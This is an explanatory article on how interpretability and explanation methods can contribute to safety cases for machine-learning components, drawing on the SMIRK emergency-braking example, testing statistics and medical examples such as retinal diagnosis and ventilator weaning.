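# Interpretability of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems: safety justifications, causal analysis and explanations for operators

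## What are a learned component, a safety case and an explanation?

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or seriously injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Aircraft, cars and many medical devices fit this description, and a growing number of them contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Before such a system enters service, someone has to argue that it is safe enough and someone else has to accept the argument. Engineers have long made such arguments for software that people can read, but a neural network is mostly a very large set of numerical weights, and people can learn almost nothing by reading them. Research in explainable AI, or interpretability, aims to produce something more readable. Whether the results strengthen the safety argument is a separate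 question from whether they help the pilot or doctor who works with the system.

### A detector inside a braking system

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, an open-source example of an emergency braking system that is small enough to follow from end to end. It runs in a driving simulator, and its only job is to brake when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network, the pedestrian detector, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a person. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects the image if it does not resemble the training data. Hand-written rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, another piece of code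 applies the brakes.

Two of these parts are learned and the rest are conventional. The system as a whole can do harm by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking", which is an emergency stop for something like a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can still avert by braking. The driver can do very little about ghost braking.

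Both hazards are distinct from errors by the detector. On one test set, the detector alone made 0.42 false detections per hundred images at distances up to 80 metres, about four times the permitted rate. The anomaly detector cut that to 0.012, but on a separate verification set it raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the ceiling of 7%. In two of 25 simulated encounters, the car hit the pedestrian although the detector had found them in the first possible frame. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left little more than a second to react.

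Because of results like these, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) treats safety as meaningful only within the wider system and its surroundings. AMLAS, which SMIRK's developers followed, is a University of York method for building safety arguments about learned components. Engineers call the conditions under which a component is meant to work, and for which its evidence holds, its operating domain. SMIRK's operating domain covers only a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, so its test results don't show how it would perform on a city street at night.

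Some engineers quantify the link between system and component. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) start from the risk that society will tolerate from the whole vehicle. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident, to derive the acceptable probability that the classifier errs on a random input in operation.

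### When data take the place of a specification

Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence in a system through verification and validation. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe verification as building the system right, which means showing that it meets its stated requirements. They describe validation as building the right system, which means showing that those requirements capture what its users need. Both conventionally follow a life cycle drawn as a V, in which engineers write requirements, turn them into a design and then code, and test the result.

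The scheme assumes that the desired behaviour is written down. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes conventional programming as deductive, because programmers settle the rules and then write them as code. Training is inductive and derives rules from examples, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. Some established tests are also less effective for trained components. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls for tests that exercise the conditions contributing to each decision in a program. This tests code with many branches thoroughly, but a typical neural network has hardly any. It is a long series of multiplications and additions, and processing a single image executes nearly all of them.

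A learned component still has written requirements. In one AMLAS example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. Because a detector outputs boxes, the engineers turn this into a testable requirement that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. This requirement does not specify what a pedestrian looks like, so the labelled images have to show it. In SMIRK's case, the pedestrians in the development images were three computer-generated adults. Borg and colleagues kept the child figure back for the final verification. Within 80 metres the system found 99.4% of the children, but beyond that distance, outside the operating domain, it missed about a quarter of them.

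Jia and colleagues note that developers in medicine often take human performance as the standard to beat, but clinicians differ from one another, their performance varies from day to day, and they may disagree on the best treatment.

A learned component can therefore fail even when nothing is broken. ISO 26262, the established safety standard for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions, while a later standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed. The weakness behind such a hazard is called an insufficiency, and the circumstance in the input that turns it into an error is called a triggering condition. SMIRK's detector has an insufficiency in detecting partly hidden pedestrians, and the partial view is the triggering condition. On one test set, it found 78% of these pedestrians, compared with more than 99% of pedestrians overall.

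### How to read a safety case

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers build it from requirements, test results and reasoning. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A safety case needs both argument and evidence because, according to *Combining software evidence*, argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without argument is unexplained.

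Many safety cases take the form of a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Its reference document is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British association of safety engineers, the Safety-Critical Systems Club. A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes how smaller claims support a larger one. Context boxes fix the meaning or scope of a claim, and circles, called solutions, point to evidence. The top of Hawkins's example, an argument about an insulin pump, reads like this in words:

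- Goal: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- Context: "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
- Strategy: take the credible hazards in the hazard log one by one.
- Supporting goals: the pump's developers have adequately addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

A reader starts at the top and checks at each step whether the lower claims, if true, would be enough to establish the one above. The lower claims are supported in the same way, until a claim is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. In SMIRK's case, such a claim might be that the component misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The operating domain would be its context, and the verification results, with their 3.2% figure, would be the circle underneath.

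The SCSC standard warns that using its notation does not make an argument true. Safety arguments are mostly inductive, so they make a conclusion more or less probable but do not prove it. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has objected more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. Hawkins accepts much of this criticism. He proposes looking for ways each claim could be false while the argument is still being built, and separating the argument about risk from the argument for trusting the evidence. For example, if a test report supports the claim that the pump limits its dose, the testers' competence belongs in the argument for trusting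 the evidence, so that it does not obscure the argument about risk.

### The families of explanation

None of this requires looking inside a network. SMIRK's safety case draws on the 34 items that AMLAS prescribes, from requirements to test logs, and its networks don't produce explanations of their outputs. Explanation methods are attractive because they might reveal something that test scores leave out, for instance that a detector responds more to the zebra crossing than to the person on it.

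The most direct approach is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short decision tree. Jia and colleagues prefer such a model wherever it performs about as well as an opaque one, but note that even a nominally simple model is hard to follow if it has too many inputs.

For other models, a separate method can produce post-hoc explanations after training. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the complex one. LIME, a well-known surrogate method, varies one input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs near that input. Feature attribution scores each input feature for its contribution to an output. SHAP, the most prominent example, treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them. For images, the scores often appear as a saliency map, which highlights the influential regions.

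A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the detector would have found the man if his coat had been lighter. Methods based on influential examples look for the training items that most influenced the model or a particular prediction. Concept-based methods such as TCAV search a network's internal activity for patterns that correspond to familiar concepts, like stripes or wheels.

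An explanation is local if it concerns a single output and global if it concerns the whole model. LIME and counterfactuals are local, a decision tree is global, and surrogates can be either. The difference matters in practice because an engineer may learn nothing about the next braking decision from a local explanation of one correct decision.

A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computes. Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that infinitely many explanations will fit a given decision but only one matches the process behind it, and that a user may be unable to tell which kind they are seeing. Researchers have devised tests for faithfulness, but faithfulness is not enough by itself. A printout of all the weights and activations in a network would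 be entirely faithful but, for any realistic problem, useless.

### Justification, causal account, explanation

People often use "explanation" for three different things. SMIRK's trouble with distant children is a good case for pulling them apart.

A justification is the set of reasons and evidence for believing a claim. (In Goal Structuring Notation, the word has a narrower meaning: a note on why the author chose a particular claim or strategy.) Here the claim is that the detector meets its requirements, and the justification is that it finds nearly all children within 80 metres and most of its misses are outside the operating domain. This argument holds even if nobody knows why the detector misses distant children.

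A causal account identifies what produced the behaviour. Borg and colleagues link the result to size, since a distant child covers very few pixels. Another possible cause is the absence of children from the development images, and the test scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two. That requires an intervention, which means setting one factor to a chosen value and observing what changes. An engineer could shrink an adult figure to a child's height, or add children to the training set and retrain the component.

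An explanation is an account given to a particular person. A driver has no use for the pixel counts or the false-negative rate, but a sentence in the handbook saying that the system may not detect a distant child might help. SMIRK gives its driver no such explanation, because it works in the background and has no driver interface.

Problems arise when one of these is used in place of another. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence that safety standards call for with the output of common explanation methods. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, which causes an error that spreads through the system. SHAP, one of the explanation methods, returns a ranked list of factors. In one driving example, the actual cause of the failure,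 a change in brightness, ranked eighth. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because the model being explained predicted the car's deviations poorly, accounting for only about 12% of the variance. Their main point, which does not depend on this example, is that a ranked list does not show which factor causes which, however good the scores are. They concede that they read "cause" in the standards in a strict sense, tied to interventions, and that a looser reading would favour causal methods less.

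### Who is asking

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) suggests establishing who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand, and when. Three audiences come up repeatedly.

Assessors decide whether a system may enter service. They have months rather than seconds to judge how it will behave, and they mainly want a justification, including some reason to think that good test results will carry over to service.

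Accident investigators need a causal account of a single past event. Sheh and Monteath class this among the uses that require the true reason behind a decision, because a merely plausible story may have little to do with the fault. They also observe that investigators may be the easiest readers to write for, since they will tolerate a difficult text.

Operators are the people who use or supervise the system in service, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and clinicians. Some methods produce results too technical for most operators, a problem Ward warns about for doctors in *Interpretability techniques*. Ward and Habli describe a system for retinal disease that instead follows the same two steps clinicians normally use. One network turns an eye scan into a map of tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can therefore follow the system's logic and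 check the map against the scan, but they can't see how either network reached its result.

It is debatable how truthful an explanation for an operator needs to be. Sheh and Monteath think that when a service robot has surprised its user, an explanation the user will understand or accept may be better than a true one. That seems harmless when the robot has taken the long way round a building. But when a clinician has to decide whether to overrule a diagnosis, a plausible but unfaithful explanation could encourage over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output.

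## What can an explanation add to testing?

Testing is the most direct way to find out how often a component fails, but simple arithmetic limits what it can establish. Those limits determine how much explanations and other evidence would have to contribute.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a component fails on a random input with unknown probability p, and engineers run n independent trials that are typical of the conditions in service. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of the trials fail, engineers by convention rule out any p that would make this chance less than one in twenty. The largest remaining p is the 95% upper bound, which solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

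If a component completes 300 trials without a failure, the results support a claim that it fails at most about 1% of the time. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them fails. Even if SMIRK had avoided a collision in all 25 of its simulated encounters, and these had been drawn at random from its operating domain, the results would have supported only a claim that it fails at most about 11% of the time.

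Many developers can manage the 30,000 trials that the 3/n rule requires to support a failure probability of one in 10,000. When Littlewood and Strigini examined the problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), that was also the lowest failure probability that British nuclear guidelines allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software. The usual requirement for airliners is much stricter, at fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure. To support the airliner requirement by testing, the 3/n rule calls for three billion hours without a failure.

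In the same year, Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. A single copy under test would run for 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

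Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the versions vote on the output, which works very well if they fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Two pedestrian detectors would have the same problem, since a person half hidden behind a van is hard for both to detect.

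Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as the test proceeds. An assessor who starts from ignorance and sees a thousand hours without failure should give even odds that the system will survive another thousand. An assessor who concludes from the same test that the system will probably survive a million hours must have more or less believed that beforehand. Most of the confidence in a very low failure rate therefore has to come from something other than the test.

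For conventional software, supporting evidence comes largely from how people wrote and checked the program. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, which is different from evidence for a particular failure rate. A short program might have no faults, but this argument can't be made for a component like SMIRK's detector, which is already known to miss some pedestrians. Supporting evidence for such a component has to show that its error rate in service will resemble its error rate in the tests.

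### Inputs the tests did not sample

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, but camera images are often not independent. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames cover about 17 minutes of driving, during which the car may pass only a handful of pedestrians. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

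The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. A failure rate describes a program in a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Dong and colleagues address this by estimating an operational profile, the distribution of inputs the component will meet in service. They combine it with evidence about how often small changes to an input cause a wrong classification. This makes better use of the tests, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the profile.

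Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, calculate how much stricter a test target must be when a component might be used outside its intended operating domain. In their example, a component has to recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany, and it may miss no more than 0.2% of them without giving a warning. To show this with 99.99% confidence, it must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 representative images. But the car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Nobody can test every possibility outside the operating domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If q is the probability of being outside the domain, the tests must show a failure rate inside it of no more than (target − q)/(1 − q). With q at 0.05%, that limit is about 0.15%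 instead of 0.2%.

Under this formula, the allowance falls to zero once q reaches 0.2%, so no test result inside the domain could be good enough. Statistics alone usually can't determine q, so Kläs and colleagues expect to combine fleet data with deliberately pessimistic expert estimates.

Simulation makes very long tests practical, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that this had shifted the limits of testing since their first paper. The doubt is then whether the test equipment is reliable, and whether the method of deciding which answers are correct is too. For a learned component, it is also uncertain whether simulated images are enough like real ones.

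### Two uses for an explanation

An explanation might give assessors a reason to expect good results to carry over to untested inputs. If a detector responds to the shape of a body and ignores the road surface, its score is more likely to hold on a different road. In the stop-sign example, such a reason might justify a less pessimistic assumption than certain failure across the French border.

An explanation might also reveal that a model gets good results by relying on the wrong cue. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma usually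 went straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. Sending them home because of this rule could have killed them. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

More tests on the same records would not have exposed the problem, because following the rule made predictions on those records more accurate. To find the problem, someone had to see the rule and know enough medicine to object to it.

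These two uses require very different standards of explanation. To find a wrong cue, engineers need only a hypothesis to test. If a saliency map suggests that a detector is responding to the zebra crossing, they can remove the crossing from the image and see what happens, and they lose little time if the map was misleading. To argue that results will carry over, they need an explanation that is faithful and that holds for inputs nobody has tried. Saliency maps of test images do not meet that standard, however many there are, because the images come from the same sample as the test score and miss the same cases.

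Experience with an explanation method would build confidence in it, but only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on every one of n earlier projects. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the method's reliability, the probability that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If engineers had used an explanation method to approve ten components and all ten had performed well in service, the same formula would give a probability of 11/12 that the eleventh would too, which is far below the confidence an aircraft needs.

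### Is an explanation needed at all?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…* (Rudin, 2019) argues against relying on post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its reader doesn't know which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the model itself.

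Rudin largely rejects the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data whose features already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. For example, a list of three rules using age, sex and number of previous offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues' readable model scored 0.858 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored slightly lower, at 0.846.

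Interpretable models are harder to use on images. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group that included Airbus, Renault and Thales, describes linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems with many inputs, and lists neural networks as effective on that kind of data. An image contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, each almost meaningless alone, so a short decision tree over pixels is unlikely to find a pedestrian. Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that justify a decision by comparing parts of the picture with examples from training, but an ordinary neural network still computes the features they compare. Rudin's proposed rule also applies only where an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one. It is a strong argument against an opaque risk score with a dozen inputs,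 but a much weaker one against SMIRK's detector.

Alex John London (2019) takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. Medical theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be false, so London trusts a carefully measured result more than a plausible explanation of its cause.

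Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area the model used, but not which feature in that area. The clinician has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used the same feature a clinician would. The three researchers recommend thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, and caution against making explanations a requirement for clinical use, but they think developers can use explanations to find faults.

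How convincing this is depends on the acceptable failure rate. If a diagnostic tool may be wrong once in a hundred cases, researchers can measure its error rate directly, and an explanation may add little. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, they can't measure the rate directly, so the advice to validate instead of explaining doesn't help. Validation at other sites also catches a wrong cue only if the cue behaves differently there. Other hospitals presumably send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care too, so the rule would have looked just as good in their records. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the problem, but it would have put patients at risk.

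The York safety researchers stand between these positions. Jia and colleagues conclude, partly from a study of weaning patients off ventilators, that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but insufficient on their own. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) similarly proposes using explanations of individual cases as "supporting validation evidence" in British clinical safety cases. This view is hard to dispute, but it leaves the question largely open until someone shows how much an explanation adds to a particular safety argument.

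### A safety case without explanations

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's safety case without relying on explanations of the system's outputs. They care about interpretability mainly because an assessor has to understand the system, and they help the assessor do so with a careful specification and open-source code.

The safety argument relies mostly on requirements, data and tests. AMLAS divides the work into six stages, each ending with its own argument: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. An assessor can therefore check where the images came from, why the engineers chose this model over others, and whether the verification images influenced training. The numerical targets are also modest enough to check easily with ordinary testing, unlike those set for aircraft. For example, the model may miss at most 7% of pedestrians.

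The narrow operating domain removes much of the need for an explanation. Borg and colleagues don't need a reason to believe that the detector's results carry over to a city at night, because they don't claim that it works there. The anomaly detector helps to enforce this limit, but it is also a network that nobody can interpret, so the case for trusting it also rests on test results.

This approach takes a lot of work. Borg and colleagues report that even a minimal domain produced a large safety case, and each extension of the domain would need new data and new tests. They also warn that synthetic training images are especially limiting for negative examples, which show things other than pedestrians. If the simulator's other objects look nothing like the objects beside real roads, the detector could have learned an easy distinction that fails outside the simulator. An explanation method might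 reveal this, but testing on photographs of real bollards and traffic cones might too, and a developer who can get the photographs should probably start with them.

### What is qualitative evidence worth?

Several recent papers try to calculate how much confidence an assessor gains from evidence other than test counts. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how strongly the answer depends on prior belief. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who starts by treating every possible failure probability as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. A more cautious assessor, who commits only to how likely the failure probability is to fall within each of three ranges and assumes the worst about everything else,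 needs to see 46,861.

The ranges are consistent with the first assessor's belief, so the difference of more than 42,000 demands comes entirely from assumptions the second assessor declined to make. If earlier evidence justified those assumptions, it would greatly reduce the testing needed. An explanation could contribute only if it gave grounds for particular probabilities, which a saliency map does not.

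After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. For some sets of cautious beliefs, no amount of later success can restore the required confidence after a single failure.

Other researchers assign confidence to the safety argument itself. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of an argument that an advanced AI model would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues found such numbers hard to justify but thought that trying to produce them improved the argument.

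If the conclusion depends on an explanation being right, the explanation becomes an eighth part of the argument. By the same arithmetic, 90% confidence in it would lower total confidence from 95% to about 86%. An explanation can raise confidence only by separately supporting a claim that already has other support.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides a method that handles both arrangements. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. Both the evidence and the steps between claims can carry uncertainty. In the worked example, the evidence is beyond doubt but each step has an uncertainty of 0.05, and belief in the top claim is 0.86. With more realistic evidence, it falls to 0.74. These figures are illustrative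 and do not describe a real system. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the same logic to update confidence while a system is in use.

Herd and colleagues point out that their formulas for combining evidence assume independent sources, an assumption that often fails when several measurements use the same dataset or model. An explanation computed from the tested model on the test images shares both with the test results, so counting it as independent evidence would exaggerate the confidence it adds.

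Their example also contains a supporting claim with no evidence, which enters the calculation as pure uncertainty. Combining it with a well-supported claim does not change the belief. An explanation that nobody has checked for faithfulness would not change it either.

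## How does an explanation become evidence in a safety case?

A feature ranking or heat map is of little use to an assessor until an engineer states what claim it should establish and gives reasons for believing that it does. Safety researchers at the University of York have worked through two medical examples. In the eye disease example, the claim is that clinicians can understand the system. In the example about patients on ventilators, explanations support different claims, such as that the model is robust.

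### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

To engineers, a pattern is a reusable argument with blanks to fill in. The top claim of Ward and Habli's pattern is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and developers have to define each of those terms. The "model" can be one network or the whole system around it. "Interpretable" can mean that people can follow how the model works, or only that they can tell which inputs affected a particular decision. The context is the setting, the time and the audience.

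Developers also have to decide why they need interpretability. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, contrasts a project that must be able to explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, with one where no accident is permissible. The second needs to predict what the model will do, and explanations of individual past decisions may not be enough for that.

Three claims support the top one:

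- Right method: the explanation is of the kind the top claim calls for, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- Right context: the right people get it, at the right time and in the place where they need it. A diagnostic tool may have to explain every result to the doctor in the clinic, while a self-driving car may only have to explain itself after an incident.
- Right format: those people can understand it.

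Faithfulness is the hardest of these to support. Ward and Habli cite research showing that an explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still mislead. It may not capture causes, a very different explanation may match equally well, and a small change in the input may produce a very different one. They therefore want evidence that an explanation is faithful and relevant, as well as satisfying to its readers. Satisfaction is probably the easiest to measure, with a questionnaire, but people can also be satisfied with a false explanation.

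Ward and Habli intend their pattern to be part of a wider safety case, which is necessary because an interpretable model can still be dangerous. The pneumonia rules that would have sent asthma patients home were readable, but that helped only because a doctor read them and objected. A safety case that uses the pattern therefore also needs a claim about what people will do with their understanding, for instance that clinicians will notice and overrule most wrong diagnoses.

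### What does the tissue map make transparent?

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to the retinal system that DeepMind published in 2018. Its first network draws the tissue map, which the second uses to make the diagnosis. The audience is the retinal clinicians, who get the map in the clinic alongside each diagnosis. The method is the system's structure, which resembles how clinicians normally work. Ward and Habli consider the method faithful by definition, because the structure is part of the system rather than an approximation of it.

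If one network maps a scan and a second makes a diagnosis from that map alone, anything the second network relies on must be in the map. A clinician who sees a patch of fluid in the scan but not in the map has found an error that could affect the diagnosis. After a wrong diagnosis, an engineer can check the map to decide which network to investigate.

The map does not show how the first network told one tissue from another, or which parts of the map led the second network to its diagnosis. The second network could be responding to a pattern that no clinician would use. The system goes through the same stages as the clinicians, but it may reason differently from one stage to the next.

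The argument also lacks evidence about people. The only evidence at the bottom of the diagram is the map and the system's structure. Ward and Habli write that the design increased clinicians' understanding and trust, but they don't cite a test with clinicians. To support a safety claim, someone would have to measure how often clinicians spot a wrong map and whether they then reject the diagnosis. The map will protect few patients if clinicians look closely at it only when they already doubt the result.

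An extra output can even create a hazard. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a decision-support system for prostate cancer that is in clinical use. Its deployment revealed hazards that the developers had not identified during design. In one, the system correctly classifies a case as positive but marks too little of the tissue. A doctor who trusted the marking could underestimate the extent of the disease.

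### A network for patients on ventilators

Jia and colleagues use explanations to support claims about a model's behaviour. Their network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. If the breathing tube is removed too early, the patient may need it back urgently, while delaying removal (extubation) causes more discomfort and a continuing risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

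Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), covers the same study and explains how the data were selected. Jia started with 8,860 admissions in MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care records. Excluding children and patients who died in hospital left 7,328, and excluding incomplete or clearly wrong records left 2,685. Jia also excluded patients who spent less than eight hours on the ventilator and those whose extubation failed, leaving 2,299.

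The evidence therefore covers about a quarter of the original admissions, all of them survivors with fairly complete records. In service, the network would also be used on patients who will die and patients with missing measurements. Each record covers one hour and has 25 features, such as age, heart rate and ventilator settings. When a value was missing, Jia used the previous one or, if there was none, a later one. A bedside system can't use later values, so using them here may have made the test a little too easy.

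The top claim of the safety argument is that the model meets the requirement. Jia and colleagues divide this claim by development phase. Explanation methods supply three of the pieces of evidence: the influence analysis, the feature ranking and the counterfactuals.

| Claim | Evidence | Marked as unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in the paper, though the thesis covers it | Yes |
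| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | Scores of six types of model | No |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence of failed extubations on one prediction | Yes |
| The software is correct | None | Yes |
| The model performs well | Scores of the same six types | No |
| The outputs have a valid clinical association | Feature ranking, compared with clinical literature and opinion | No |
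| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Yes |

### Is the best model good enough?

Jia and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The chosen model, a convolutional neural network, scored 0.923. Logistic regression, a weighted sum that people can read directly, scored 0.827, and a decision tree scored 0.808. A support vector machine scored 0.826, a plainer neural network 0.784 and a random forest 0.748.

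These scores support two claims in the argument. One is that no interpretable model would do as well. A gap of almost 0.1 is large, and it probably isn't all due to how the researchers set up the models. But the other models' scores were not very stable. In the thesis, the support vector machine scored only 0.61 and the decision tree 0.74, while the network scored 0.94 after what Jia describes as extensive tuning. Accuracy in the thesis was 86% for the network, 82% for logistic regression and 87% for the random forest. The comparison also leaves out generalized additive models, which Jia and colleagues list as interpretable. They were an obvious candidate, since the readable pneumonia model is one of them.

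The evidence for the other claim, that performance is adequate, is the wrong kind. The network outperformed five alternatives, but the requirement doesn't specify what score is good enough or how many premature extubations are acceptable in exchange for fewer late ones. A single AUC figure also combines both kinds of error.

AMLAS has a stage for settling this. In the worked example by Paterson and colleagues, a car has to recognise stop signs. They use the tolerable number of missed signs and the distance the car needs to brake to derive a requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They also require false detections to be less than 1% per frame. An equivalent for the ventilator would set separate limits on predicting readiness too early and too late.

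### Should the network learn from failed extubations?

Sometimes clinicians take a patient's breathing tube out and have to put it back within 48 hours. Jia and colleagues had to decide whether to include these failed extubations in the training data. If the tube came out too soon, training on the record would teach the network to treat an unready patient as ready. They trained one network with the failed extubations and one without, and overall accuracy differed only slightly. They then picked a test case at random from those on which the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, which matched the record. The other network predicted that the patient was ready.

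To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one prediction would change if a training example counted slightly more. For trained weights θ, error L, training example z and test case t, the formula is:

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) shows how the error on z changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. Multiplying the gradient by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the weights that extra emphasis on z would cause. Multiplying that shift by the gradient for the test case gives the resulting change in its error. If the result is positive, z makes this prediction worse.

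Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential examples from such patients, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore excluded these patients, and they use the analysis in their argument as evidence that the choice of trained model respects the safety requirement.

This is a sensible debugging step but weak evidence. Failed extubations accounted for at most 14% of the patients, so about two of the 15 might have been failures by chance alone. The analysis also covers only one prediction, which the network trained on the failures got wrong.

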